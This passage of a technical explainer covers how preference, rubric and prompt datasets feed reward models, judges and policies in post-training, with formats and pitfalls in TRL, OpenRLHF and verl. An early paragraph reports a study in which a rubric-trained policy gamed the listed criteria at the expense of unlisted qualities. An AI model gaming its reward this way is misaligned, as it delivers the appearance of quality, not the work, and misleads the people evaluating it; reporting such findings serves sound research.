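Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not. "About six minutes" meets the first two criteria and scores 5/6, or 0.83. "Boil it until it is ready, then serve" makes no false claims but meets neither of the other criteria, so it scores 0.33. The answer with peeling tips and a false claim about brown eggs beat a plain "Six minutes" under UltraFeedback's averaging. It scores only 0.5 here because the team decided in advance how many points a false claim should lose.

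*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) points out that a rubric reward is the same as RLVR if a program can check every criterion. It uses GRPO to train on checkable and partly checkable tasks together. The method in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) can also grade responses to one prompt with a combination of rubric scores, an overall score and checks by code.

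Rubrics make the reward easier to inspect, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that they also make it depend strongly on the quality of the judge. However, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that even when a stronger judge gave the rewards, judges that used the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the model from before training. The policy had apparently learned to meet the listed criteria at the expense of qualities the rubric left out.

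### Reference responses

Another option is to give the grader an example of a good response:

```json
{"prompt": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "reference": "Six minutes in boiling water, then a minute under the cold tap."}
```

In *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models called POLAR that read the prompt, a reference response and the policy's response together. For reinforcement learning, they paired 1.25 million prompts with reference responses from GPT-4o, OpenAI o1, DeepSeek-R1 or DeepSeek-V3, without using human annotators.

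People did help to train the reward model, but only after a long first stage without them. In that stage, one language model wrote two responses to a prompt, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and a different model wrote a third, $b$. With $a_1$ as the reference, the reward model learned to score $a_2$ above $b$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss, but the label records which model wrote each response, not which response is better. The larger POLAR model trained on 3.6 trillion tokens of such text, generated by 184 models and saved checkpoints. Company staff then ranked three responses to each of about 150,000 prompts. The best response became the reference, and the reward model learned to score the second-best above the worst.

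Dou and colleagues also tested whether the policy could simply imitate the references. They fine-tuned three models on the same prompts and references that they used for PPO, then averaged the results over 20 benchmarks:

| Policy | Before training | SFT on the references | PPO with POLAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 56.5 | 56.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 55.0 | 54.7 | 60.9 |
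| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 64.5 | 65.8 | 70.5 |

Imitation barely helped, while PPO added about six points. But PPO also benefited from the human rankings and the long first stage of reward model training, which SFT did not use. Other runs with the InternLM3 policy separate these effects. An ordinary reward model trained on the same human rankings, without references, brought the policy to 59.7. Adding references raised this to 60.8, and adding the first training stage raised it to 63.2. The references therefore contributed about one point.

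POLAR does more than measure how similar two texts are. On a test of human preferences, the smaller POLAR model picked the better response 74.0% of the time, compared with 65.5% for choosing the response closest in meaning to the reference. References help only if the grader has learned to use them. When Dou and colleagues added the reference to the input of two existing reward models, the models' accuracy fell by about two points.

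### Preference pairs as prompts for a judge

A language model that judges responses can itself learn through reinforcement learning. Its prompts come from a preference dataset:

```json
{"prompt": "A user asked how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Response 1: Boil it until it is ready, then serve. Response 2: Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap. Which response is better? Give your reasons, then end with 1 or 2.",
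 "answer": "2"}
```

The judge is now the policy. Its prompt includes both compared responses, and its own response is an explanation followed by a verdict. The human label is the answer key. The judge doesn't learn to write the chosen response, and no Bradley-Terry loss compares two scores. **A preference dataset has become a prompt dataset with checkable answers.**

Researchers call such a judge a generative reward model because it writes text before giving a preference. *RightDiff* (2026) lists several, including RM-R1, whose training uses critiques or reinforcement learning.

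*Rewarding Creativity* (2026) uses one preference dataset in two ways to train a model that judges stories. A teacher model's explanations serve as SFT demonstrations for the story pairs it judges consistently. For pairs where the teacher is inconsistent or influenced by the order of the stories, its explanations are too unreliable to train on, but the human label is still usable. These pairs become prompts for reinforcement learning, with a reward when the judge's verdict matches the label. The trained judge then supplies rewards for a policy that writes stories.

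This answer key is weaker than one for maths because a judge that guesses is right half the time, while a random guess at the number of egg batches would usually be wrong. Eight guesses about the same pair will almost always include both right and wrong verdicts, so GRPO updates the judge even though its explanations had no bearing on which verdicts were right. The label can also be wrong or reflect just one person's taste.

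Showing a judging model each pair in both orders makes guessing less rewarding. The system in *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026), which works with images as well as text, rewards a verdict with +1 if it matches the human label and −1 if it doesn't. It adds another +1 only when the verdicts for both orders are correct. A judge that always picks the first response never earns that bonus, and one that guesses earns it about a quarter of the time.

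The answer key can also keep information that a chosen-rejected pair loses. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared responses from AI agents that handle private information. *PrivacyAlign* converted each vote to a number from −2 to +2, with 0 for a tie, and trained the judge to predict the average. This kept narrow wins and ties in the data. The judge also learned to predict whether each response leaked private information.

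Some judges compare responses in pairs, so they don't directly give each response its own reward. PrivacyAlign's judge compares every pair in a group, which takes 28 comparisons for eight responses. The judge in *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) scores each response separately against a rubric, although it is trained on preference pairs. It receives a reward for scoring the preferred response above its average score for the other one. The same pairs also train the model that writes the rubrics, which receives a reward when the judge uses its rubric and reaches the same ranking as the human.

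### Test results as preference pairs

Checked prompts can also produce a preference dataset. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CODESCALER*, started with 24,000 coding problems that came with reliable tests. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on these problems with GRPO and kept the programs it wrote along the way. A program that passed every test could become a chosen response, and one that failed any test could become a rejected response to the same problem:

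```json
{"prompt": "Write a Python function batches(eggs, size) that returns the number of batches needed.",
 "chosen": "def batches(eggs, size): return -(-eggs // size)",
 "rejected": "def batches(eggs, size): return eggs // size + 1"}
```

The chosen program rounds up correctly, while the rejected one fails the test with 96 eggs, so nobody had to compare the two. The team also added rejected programs from a different problem to teach the reward model to check whether the code answers the question. A looser rule that accepted programs passing more than 80% of the tests led to worse results.

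The resulting reward model, CodeScaler, can score a program without running it, but its scores have no natural zero. A working program might score −3, so giving broken code a reward of 0 could rank it above working code. Zhu and colleagues passed each score $z$ through $\ln(1+e^z)$, which is always positive and turns −3 into about 0.05. They then gave 0 to any response with no syntactically valid Python code block.

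They compared policies trained on CodeScaler's scores with policies trained on test results. These are the averages over four coding benchmarks:

| Training problems | 8B model, tests | 8B model, CodeScaler | 14B model, tests | 14B model, CodeScaler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCoder (the original 24,000) | 37.0 | 38.6 | 39.1 | 43.4 |
| KodCode | 33.5 | 35.3 | 37.7 | 39.4 |
| rStarCoder | 35.4 | 36.1 | 38.4 | 40.6 |

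CodeScaler was trained on test results, yet it gave better rewards than the tests themselves. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to its more detailed scores. If eight programs all fail the tests, each one gets a reward of 0 and GRPO has no signal to learn from, but CodeScaler can still rank them. It also had the advantage of training on rollouts from an earlier reinforcement learning run. Its lead over the tests on KodCode and rStarCoder shows that it works on problems outside its preference data, although the tests in those collections are automatically generated and less reliable than DeepCoder's.

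General preference data was a poor substitute. On DeepCoder, the 8-billion-parameter policy scored only 29.3 when trained with Skywork-Reward-V2 and 33.2 when trained with an earlier reward model for code.

CodeScaler is most useful for problems without tests. Zhu and colleagues expanded the training set from 24,000 to 44,000 problems, used CodeScaler for all the rewards, and reached an average of 39.6. The new problems needed no tests, but CodeScaler had relied on the tests for the original 24,000 to learn what correct code looks like.

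### Several graders in one pipeline

A general assistant needs to solve equations and write wedding speeches, so many teams combine checked and learned rewards. During Nemotron 3.5 Super's main reinforcement learning stage, the training code sent each response to the checker or reward model for that type of prompt. A prompt's domain tag can therefore determine how a response is rewarded. The mix included 2,847 competitive programming problems, for which a program earned a reward of 1 if it got full marks on the tests and 0 otherwise. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites a study in which combining checked rewards for closed questions with rubrics for open ones worked better than either alone.

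NVIDIA's Nemotron-Cascade team used its graders one after another. It began with RLHF on prompts from the reward model's own preference dataset, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable. It removed maths and competitive programming prompts from this stage, since checkers could grade those more reliably later. Leaving the maths prompts in had lowered the score on AIME 2025 by 2%. Separate stages for instruction-following, maths, code and software engineering came next. The results for one 8-billion-parameter model show how the graders affected different skills:

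| Benchmark | After SFT | After RLHF | After all stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (general chat) | 70.0 | 90.1 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (checkable instructions) | 70.8 | 50.1 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (maths) | 72.8 | 75.0 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 56.7 | 67.2 | 71.1 |

RLHF improved general chat but lowered the instruction-following score by 20.7 points. Wang and colleagues think this happened partly because the reward model gave higher scores to responses with qualities people like, even when those qualities conflicted with strict instructions. The later stages more than reversed the drop and lowered the ArenaHard score by only 2.2 points. RLHF also raised the coding score by 10.5 points, although it used no coding prompts. The team attributes this gain to shorter, less repetitive reasoning that fits within the length limit.

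*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from another NVIDIA team, reports that training on one type of task at a time caused severe losses on others, while training on all 21 task environments together gave steady gains. The two teams used different models and data, so their results don't settle which approach is better. Later pipelines combine the two. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) keeps separate stages but trains on several domains together in one of them, and it moves RLHF from the start to the middle. Nemotron 3 Super follows its combined stage with one for software engineering, where rollouts are slow, and another for RLHF. ByteDance's finding that checked rewards are harder to exploit is a reason to train on them first, but Nemotron-Cascade got good results with RLHF first.

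These pipelines still use human comparisons, mainly to train the judge. The generative reward model for Nemotron 3 Super was trained on HelpSteer3, selected votes from Chatbot Arena, and newer human preference data. It gave rewards during both the combined stage and the final RLHF stage. The team also gave this judge written principles to guide the policy on safety and on how the model describes itself.

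For Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used another route from preference data to the finished model. It first trained a separate copy of the model, called the alignment teacher, mainly with RLHF. A generative reward model compared each of the teacher's responses with a fixed response from another model, Gemma 4 31B, and averaged the scores on several rubrics. The fixed response was only a standard of comparison, and the teacher did not learn to imitate it.

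The main model, or student, then learned from the alignment teacher and from other teachers for subjects such as reasoning and vision. The records for this stage needed only a prompt and a way to choose the teacher. The student wrote a response $y$, and each token $y_t$ got its own advantage from the teacher's probabilities:

$$A_t = \log \pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

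If the teacher assigns a token twice the probability that the student does, the token has an advantage of 0.69, and training makes the student more likely to write it. The alignment teacher was used for 20% of the prompts in the first round of this training and 30% in the second. No reward model scored the student's responses at this stage, but the alignment teacher had been trained with RLHF, so its probabilities reflected the preferences learned there.

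## Why are the two confused, and how do file formats matter?

A team can use the same file of preference pairs to train a reward model, a judge or the policy itself, or can use only its prompts. The file's name rarely shows the intended use, so people often mean different things by "RLHF data". Confusion in code does more damage than confusion in conversation, because many mistakes cause no error message, so training finishes but produces a worse model.

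### One pair, five uses

Every preference record contains a prompt, which makes a preference dataset look like a prompt dataset with extra columns. What matters is how the training code uses the record. The egg question's preference pair could serve any of these purposes:

| Purpose | What the code takes from the pair | Text the model learns from | Model that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model training | Prompt and both responses | Both responses | Reward model |
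| DPO | Prompt and both responses | Both responses | Policy |
| SFT | Prompt and chosen response | The chosen response | Policy |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompt | A new response from the policy | Policy |
| Training a judge | Everything, with both responses inside the judge's prompt | A new verdict from the judge | Judge |

Well-known datasets appear in several of these rows. The opening example in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, a guide to DPO in the TRL library, trains a small policy on UltraFeedback's pairs. For PPO, Ivison and colleagues used only the dataset's prompts.

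HH-RLHF has also been used for both reward modelling and DPO. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained preference models, its name for reward models, on human comparisons. An old version of Hugging Face's *Reward Modeling* also used HH-RLHF as its example of reward model data. PyTorch's *Preference Datasets*, an older guide to the torchtune training library, loads the same dataset for DPO. The guide's first sentence links preference datasets to reward modelling, but its second says that torchtune uses them for DPO.

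The term "RLHF dataset" adds to the confusion because it can refer to either kind. The HH-RLHF dataset contains preference pairs, but in verl, an open-source reinforcement learning library, the code that loads prompts for the policy is called `RLHFDataset`.

Documentation can add to the confusion. The DPO guide states that DPO requires a preference dataset, but its entry for the training data lists language modeling and prompt-completion data. Someone probably copied the entry from the documentation for Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer*, which takes those types. The examples in the DPO guide all use preference pairs and show more reliably what the trainer requires.

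### Pairs can become prompts, but not the reverse

Turning a preference dataset into a prompt dataset takes one line of code:

```python
prompts = pairs.remove_columns(["chosen", "rejected"])
```

A prompt list taken from preference pairs usually needs some cleaning. With UltraFeedback's pairs, each prompt would appear more than five times on average. Prompts whose responses had fewer ties would appear more often, and prompts whose responses all tied would be missing. Taking the prompts from the original dataset avoids duplicates and missing prompts.

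No such shortcut exists in the other direction. To turn 10,000 prompts into preference pairs, a team has to generate at least 20,000 responses and then have someone compare them. At HelpSteer3's rate of three to five judgements per comparison, that means 30,000 to 50,000 judgements. **Deleting columns turns preference data into prompts, but turning prompts into preference data takes new responses and new judgements.**

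Hugging Face's table of conversions between dataset types has a recipe for turning preference pairs into prompts, but none for turning prompts into anything else. It also has no recipes for converting language modeling data, in which each record is one continuous text. Such a record may contain both a prompt and a response, but nothing marks the boundary between them.

Some format conversions can produce wrong labels. TRL can split preference pairs into single labelled responses for KTO, but a bad response may have been chosen just because it beat a worse one. Hugging Face therefore suggests checking each response's absolute quality first, for example with a reward model. But reward scores are hard to compare across prompts, so human ratings are safer if the dataset has them.

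The order of the rows can matter too. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, TRL's version of KTO estimates how far the policy has drifted by matching each prompt with a response from elsewhere in the batch. That response should belong to a different prompt, but if a converted file puts both responses to the egg question side by side, the question may be matched with its own other response.

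### What each TRL trainer reads

TRL has a separate trainer for each method, and each one expects particular columns. These are the types in Hugging Face's guide as of March 2026:

| Dataset type | Main columns | Trainers |
|---|---|---|
| Language modeling | `text` or `messages` | SFT |
| Prompt-completion | `prompt`, `completion` | SFT, GKD |
| Prompt-only | `prompt` | GRPO, RLOO, online DPO, Nash-MD, XPO |
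| Preference | `chosen`, `rejected`, usually `prompt` | Reward model, DPO, CPO, ORPO, KTO, BCO |
| Unpaired preference | `prompt`, `completion`, `label` | KTO, BCO |
| Stepwise supervision | `prompt`, `completions`, `labels` | PRM |
| Tokenized language modeling | Text already converted to tokens | PPO |

Most of the less familiar names refer to methods closely related to those covered earlier. RLOO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that, like GRPO, compares several responses to one prompt. CPO and ORPO learn from pairs without a reference model, and BCO learns from single labelled responses, as KTO does. GKD trains a student model with help from a teacher model, and PRM trains a reward model that scores each step of a solution.

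You can't reliably tell from a method's name which kind of dataset it uses. DPO uses ready-made preference pairs, but online DPO needs only prompts. XPO also needs only prompts, even though its name stands for exploratory preference optimization.

PPO's entry is the most misleading because "language modeling" suggests a complete text, but the tokens should come from prompts alone. If someone tokenized complete conversations, the policy would generate responses to text that already contained an answer.

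Each type comes in two formats. In the standard format, a prompt is a single string, like those in most of the egg records so far. In the conversational format, it is a list of messages, each with a role:

```json
{"prompt": [{"role": "user",
             "content": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?"}]}
```

TRL applies the model's chat template to conversational data automatically, but it leaves standard strings as they are. The same question can therefore reach the model with or without role markers. Some datasets use other names for the message fields, such as "from" and "value" instead of "role" and "content". Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* describes a function that renames them.

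### OpenRLHF, verl and an older layout

TRL users usually rename their columns to match the trainer. OpenRLHF, another open-source library, lets users name the columns in the training command instead. In OpenRLHF's *Supervised & Preference Training (SFT / RM / DPO)*, the example commands for a reward model and for DPO use the same dataset, "chosen" and "rejected" columns, and starting model, so the data alone doesn't show which kind of model will be trained. The main difference is that one command runs `train_rm` and the other runs `train_dpo`, though the output folder and some training settings, such as the learning rate, also differ.

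OpenRLHF's reward model trainer can also read a `margin` column, for a margin loss like the one Meta used for Llama 2.

Reinforcement learning uses a different option, `prompt_dataset`. In the maths example in OpenRLHF's *Quick Start*, one column holds the prompt and another, called "label", holds data for the program that calculates the reward. In a KTO record, by contrast, "label" is a true-or-false judgement of a response already in the file.

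verl has its own layout for prompts, which verl's *Prepare Data (Parquet) for Post-Training* describes. A record for the egg-batch question might look like this:

```json
{"data_source": "egg_maths",
 "prompt": [{"role": "user",
             "content": "A café boils eggs 12 at a time. How many batches does it need for 100 eggs?"}],
 "ability": "maths",
 "reward_model": {"ground_truth": "9"},
 "extra_info": {"split": "train"}}
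```

The `reward_model` field contains only the correct answer, despite its name. The `data_source` field determines which reward function verl uses, though its name suggests that it just records where the question came from. A careless rename could leave a maths answer without a suitable checker or send it to the wrong one. MedVision, a medical imaging benchmark, used much the same record layout for verl in July 2026, with an added field for images.

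An older layout for preference data gives the two responses neutral names and records the judgement separately:

```json
{"input_text": "How long should I boil an egg if I want a soft yolk?",
 "candidate_0": "Boil it until it is ready, then serve.",
 "candidate_1": "Lower it into boiling water for six minutes, then hold it under the cold tap.",
 "choice": 1}
```

The matching prompt records have only `input_text`. If the candidates are still in the order annotators saw them, a team can check whether annotators tended to pick the first one, but the chosen-rejected layout doesn't preserve that order.

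The numbering is easy to misread because a `choice` of 1 means `candidate_1`, which is the second response. A conversion script that treats 1 as "the first response" swaps chosen and rejected in every pair. Naming the wrong columns in an OpenRLHF command would do the same.

Accuracy on held-out pairs won't reveal the swap, because the same script has swapped those labels too. A reward model that matches the swapped labels 70% of the time looks normal, but it matches the real judgements only 30% of the time. When Malik and colleagues deliberately flipped labels, one policy ended up much worse than it was before PPO. To catch the mistake, a team can read some of the converted pairs or test the reward model on a benchmark that someone else labelled.

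### Where does the prompt end?

In some preference files, the prompt is implicit, meaning it has no column of its own and appears at the start of both the chosen and the rejected text. Hugging Face recommends explicit prompts for DPO but implicit ones for reward model training. A reward model takes the prompt and response as one text, so it doesn't need the boundary between them.

To make an implicit prompt explicit, TRL takes the longest opening that the two texts share. This works well for the conversational format, where TRL compares whole messages. Plain text has no message boundaries, so the function can take too much. Consider this record:

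```json
{"chosen": "Is a brown egg healthier than a white one? No, it is just a different colour.",
 "rejected": "Is a brown egg healthier than a white one? No, it is worse."}
```

Both responses open with "No, it is", so those words end up in the prompt:

```json
{"prompt": "Is a brown egg healthier than a white one? No, it is",
 "chosen": " just a different colour.",
 "rejected": " worse."}
```

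The cut can even fall in the middle of a word. For example, "Boil it for six minutes" and "Boil it for seven minutes" are identical up to and including the "s" in "six" and "seven".

Standard DPO is less sensitive to this mistake than one might expect. Write $s$ for the shared words, and $y_c'$ and $y_r'$ for what is left of the two responses. The policy's probability for a whole response is its probability for $s$ times its probability for the rest, so $s$ cancels in the comparison:

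$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(s, y_c' \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(s, y_r' \mid x)} = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c' \mid x, s)}{\pi_\theta(y_r' \mid x, s)}$$

The same holds for the reference model, so the loss doesn't change as long as the text splits into the same tokens. Reward model training is also unaffected if the code rejoins the pieces. The loss does change in the version of DPO that divides by response length, because the responses are now shorter.

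The extracted prompts do the most harm when a team uses them for reinforcement learning. The policy would have to continue from "No, it is", so it wouldn't be trained to choose between yes and no. If the code wraps the text in a chat template, those words become part of the user's question. The usual symptom is responses that start in the middle of a sentence.

Datasets with several pairs per prompt allow an automatic check of prompt extraction, because all the pairs for one question should give the same prompt. If extraction cuts too late, they give several versions, such as one ending in "No, it is" and another ending in "No", and the number of distinct prompts will exceed the number in the source dataset.

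Extracting the prompt by whole messages can also fail. In the HH-RLHF record that PyTorch's guide displays, both conversations start with a request for help with a grandmother's phone, and the assistant's first replies differ. The rejected conversation ends there, but the chosen one continues with another message from the user. TRL's function would treat everything after the first message as the chosen "response", including the user's words. DPO could then train the policy to write the user's messages as well as the assistant's. In ordinary chat data, the chosen and rejected responses should each be a single assistant message after extraction.

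Missing spaces can also cause errors. In the standard format, the response " blue." starts with a space so that it joins correctly onto "The sky is". One example in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* omits this space from the chosen response. The prompt is "The sun is", the chosen response is "in the sky.", and the rejected response is " in the sea." Joining them gives "The sun isin the sky." and "The sun is in the sea."

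A missing space in one response is harmless, but if a script drops the leading space from all the chosen responses and only the chosen responses, the reward model can learn to identify them by the missing space. Its accuracy will then quickly approach 100%, which should make a team suspicious because people often disagree about preferences. Counting how many chosen and rejected responses start with a space would reveal the cause.

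### Markers, stop tokens and templates

A chat template surrounds each message with markers that identify the speaker. A prompt must end with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, so that the model's next words are a reply. A complete conversation ends with a stop token instead.

TRL uses the column name to decide which ending to add to the text, so renaming a column changes what the policy reads. Hugging Face demonstrates this with one user message and the template of Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft. The text ends with the marker for the assistant's turn if the message is in a `prompt` column, and with an end-of-text token if it is in a `messages` column.

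If a prompt doesn't end with the assistant marker, the policy may add to the user's question or write the marker itself before answering. If the prompt ends with an end-of-text token, the policy may start an unrelated text. Printing the first few responses with the markers visible makes either problem obvious, but many tools hide these markers by default.

Before chat templates were common, plain-text datasets often used a written cue, such as the "[summary]:" that ended every prompt in one summarising dataset. Prompts for the reward model, prompts for the policy and requests to the finished model all ended this way.

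Responses in training data need a stop token too. If a script removes it from the SFT or DPO data, the policy may not learn when to stop. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* lists two measurements that help detect this: the share of responses cut off by the length limit and the average length of the rest. If nearly every response hits the limit, even for simple questions, a missing stop token is a likely cause.

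The reward model and the policy need different templates whenever a team pairs its policy with a public reward model from another family. Before scoring each rollout, the code should remove the policy's markers, apply the reward model's template, and tokenize the text again, because token number 500 can stand for different words in the two models.

Even within one library, templates can differ between stages. OpenRLHF's example command for SFT puts plain "User" and "Assistant" labels around each question, while its reward model and DPO commands use the chat template that comes with the model. The examples don't conflict, because the reward model and DPO commands start from a different, ready-made SFT model. But a team that adapted all three commands for its own model could train it on one format in SFT and another afterwards.

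A template can also add text that isn't in the record. Hugging Face gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss models, whose template inserts a description of the model, the current date and a setting for how much to reason. A preference pair and a rollout could therefore differ in these details even if their prompts are identical. The gpt-oss format also stores the model's reasoning and answer in separate fields, so a script that copies only the answer would lose the reasoning.

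The code also has to read the score at the right position. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Anthropic added a special end-of-context token to each sample and had the preference model predict its score at that token. Scoring code that left out this token would read the score at a position where the model had not learned to give one.

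Padding can cause the same problem. Texts in a batch have different lengths, so the code fills the shorter ones with padding tokens. OpenRLHF's example for using a trained reward model reads the score at the last position, so the padding must be on the left. With padding on the right, the last position in every text except the longest would be a padding token. The score for an answer about eggs would then depend on the lengths of the other answers in the batch.

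A team can catch most of these scoring problems by scoring a few dozen preference pairs twice, first with the code that evaluated the reward model and then with the code that will supply rewards during reinforcement learning. The reward model and the texts are the same, so the scores should match apart from tiny rounding differences. If they don't, the template, the tokens, the padding or the final token must differ between the two runs.

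### Pairs that become identical

Training code often cuts texts that exceed a length limit. In August 2026, TRL's DPO trainer by default limited the prompt and response together to 1,024 tokens and kept the start of longer texts. OpenRLHF's reward model and DPO examples set the limit to 8,192 tokens.

At about four characters per token, an average prompt and response from HelpSteer3 total roughly 1,080 tokens. A limit of 1,024 tokens would therefore cut off the end of the response even in an average record.

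Truncating the end of a response matters most when that part determines which response is better. For example, two solutions to a maths problem may have the same working and differ only in the final answer. If truncation removes that answer, the chosen and rejected texts become identical. They also become identical whenever the prompt alone fills the length limit, because nothing remains of either response.

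The model learns nothing from such a pair because the two scores are always equal, so the loss stays at 0.69 and the effects on the model's weights cancel. The pair still uses computing time, and it lowers the accuracy that TRL reports during DPO training, because a pair counts as correct only if the chosen response has the higher implicit reward. A team could mistake the lower accuracy for a sign of noisy labels.

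The label can also stop making sense when the two responses in a pair still differ. If annotators rejected a response because of a false claim in its last paragraph, removing that paragraph removes the reason for the rejection.

Keeping the end of the text instead would preserve the responses but cut off the start of the prompt. Hugging Face plans to remove that option from the DPO trainer in version 2.0. The remaining choices are to raise the length limit, turn it off, or drop the pairs that don't fit. For models that read images, Hugging Face recommends turning the limit off, because truncation can remove part of an image and cause an easily noticed error.

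### Prompts that already contain an answer

A preference file with a prompt column can go straight into TRL's GRPO trainer. According to Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the data must have a "prompt" column and the trainer ignores any others, although a reward function may still read them, for example to look up a correct answer. The run will probably start without an error and use the file as a prompt dataset. That is a legitimate use, but a team might think it was training on the human judgements when they had no effect.

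A file with implicit prompts has no "prompt" column, so the trainer can't use it as it is. Renaming "chosen" to "prompt" doesn't solve the problem, because the policy then receives the egg question together with the six-minute answer. It might continue that answer with something like "Enjoy your egg!", write a second answer, or stop immediately.

The problem may not be obvious from the reward model's scores. If the model scores the whole text, which already contains a good answer to the question, the score is high almost regardless of what the policy added. Rewards start high and hardly rise, and the responses in a GRPO group get similar scores. TRL's GRPO trainer reports the share of prompts whose rewards are all equal, but a learned reward model rarely produces exact ties, so the overall spread of rewards is more informative.

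A team can find these records by checking who wrote the last message in each prompt and investigating any prompt that ends with an assistant message. In Anthropic's preference data, the prompt always begins and ends with a human message. Prompts in newer datasets may also end with a tool result, such as confirmation that a kitchen timer is running, because the assistant speaks next in that case too.

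For plain text, the team can search each prompt for the chosen response from the original pair. Any match beyond a few common words suggests the answer has leaked into the prompt.

### A short inspection

For ordinary chat data in the conversational format, a few lines of code can check every record. Here `to_tokens` applies the chat template and converts the text to tokens:

```python
for pair in preference_data:
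    prompt, chosen, rejected = pair["prompt"], pair["chosen"], pair["rejected"]
    assert prompt[-1]["role"] in ("user", "tool")
    assert len(chosen) == len(rejected) == 1
    assert to_tokens(prompt + chosen)[:limit] != to_tokens(prompt + rejected)[:limit]

for record in prompt_data:
    assert record["prompt"][-1]["role"] in ("user", "tool")
```

The code stops at the first record that fails. On a large dataset, counting the failures is more useful, because three bad records in 100,000 hardly matter but 30,000 do.

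Someone should then read 20 preference pairs as the exact text the reward model will receive, and choose the better response in each before looking at the label. Agreement is typically about 73%, so the reader should match the label in around 15 of the 20. A result near five suggests that the labels are reversed.

Last, before any training, the team can run the policy on one batch from the prompt dataset, then read the prompts, responses and scores side by side. The responses should start as replies and stop on their own, and the team should be able to see why the best one scored higher than the worst.
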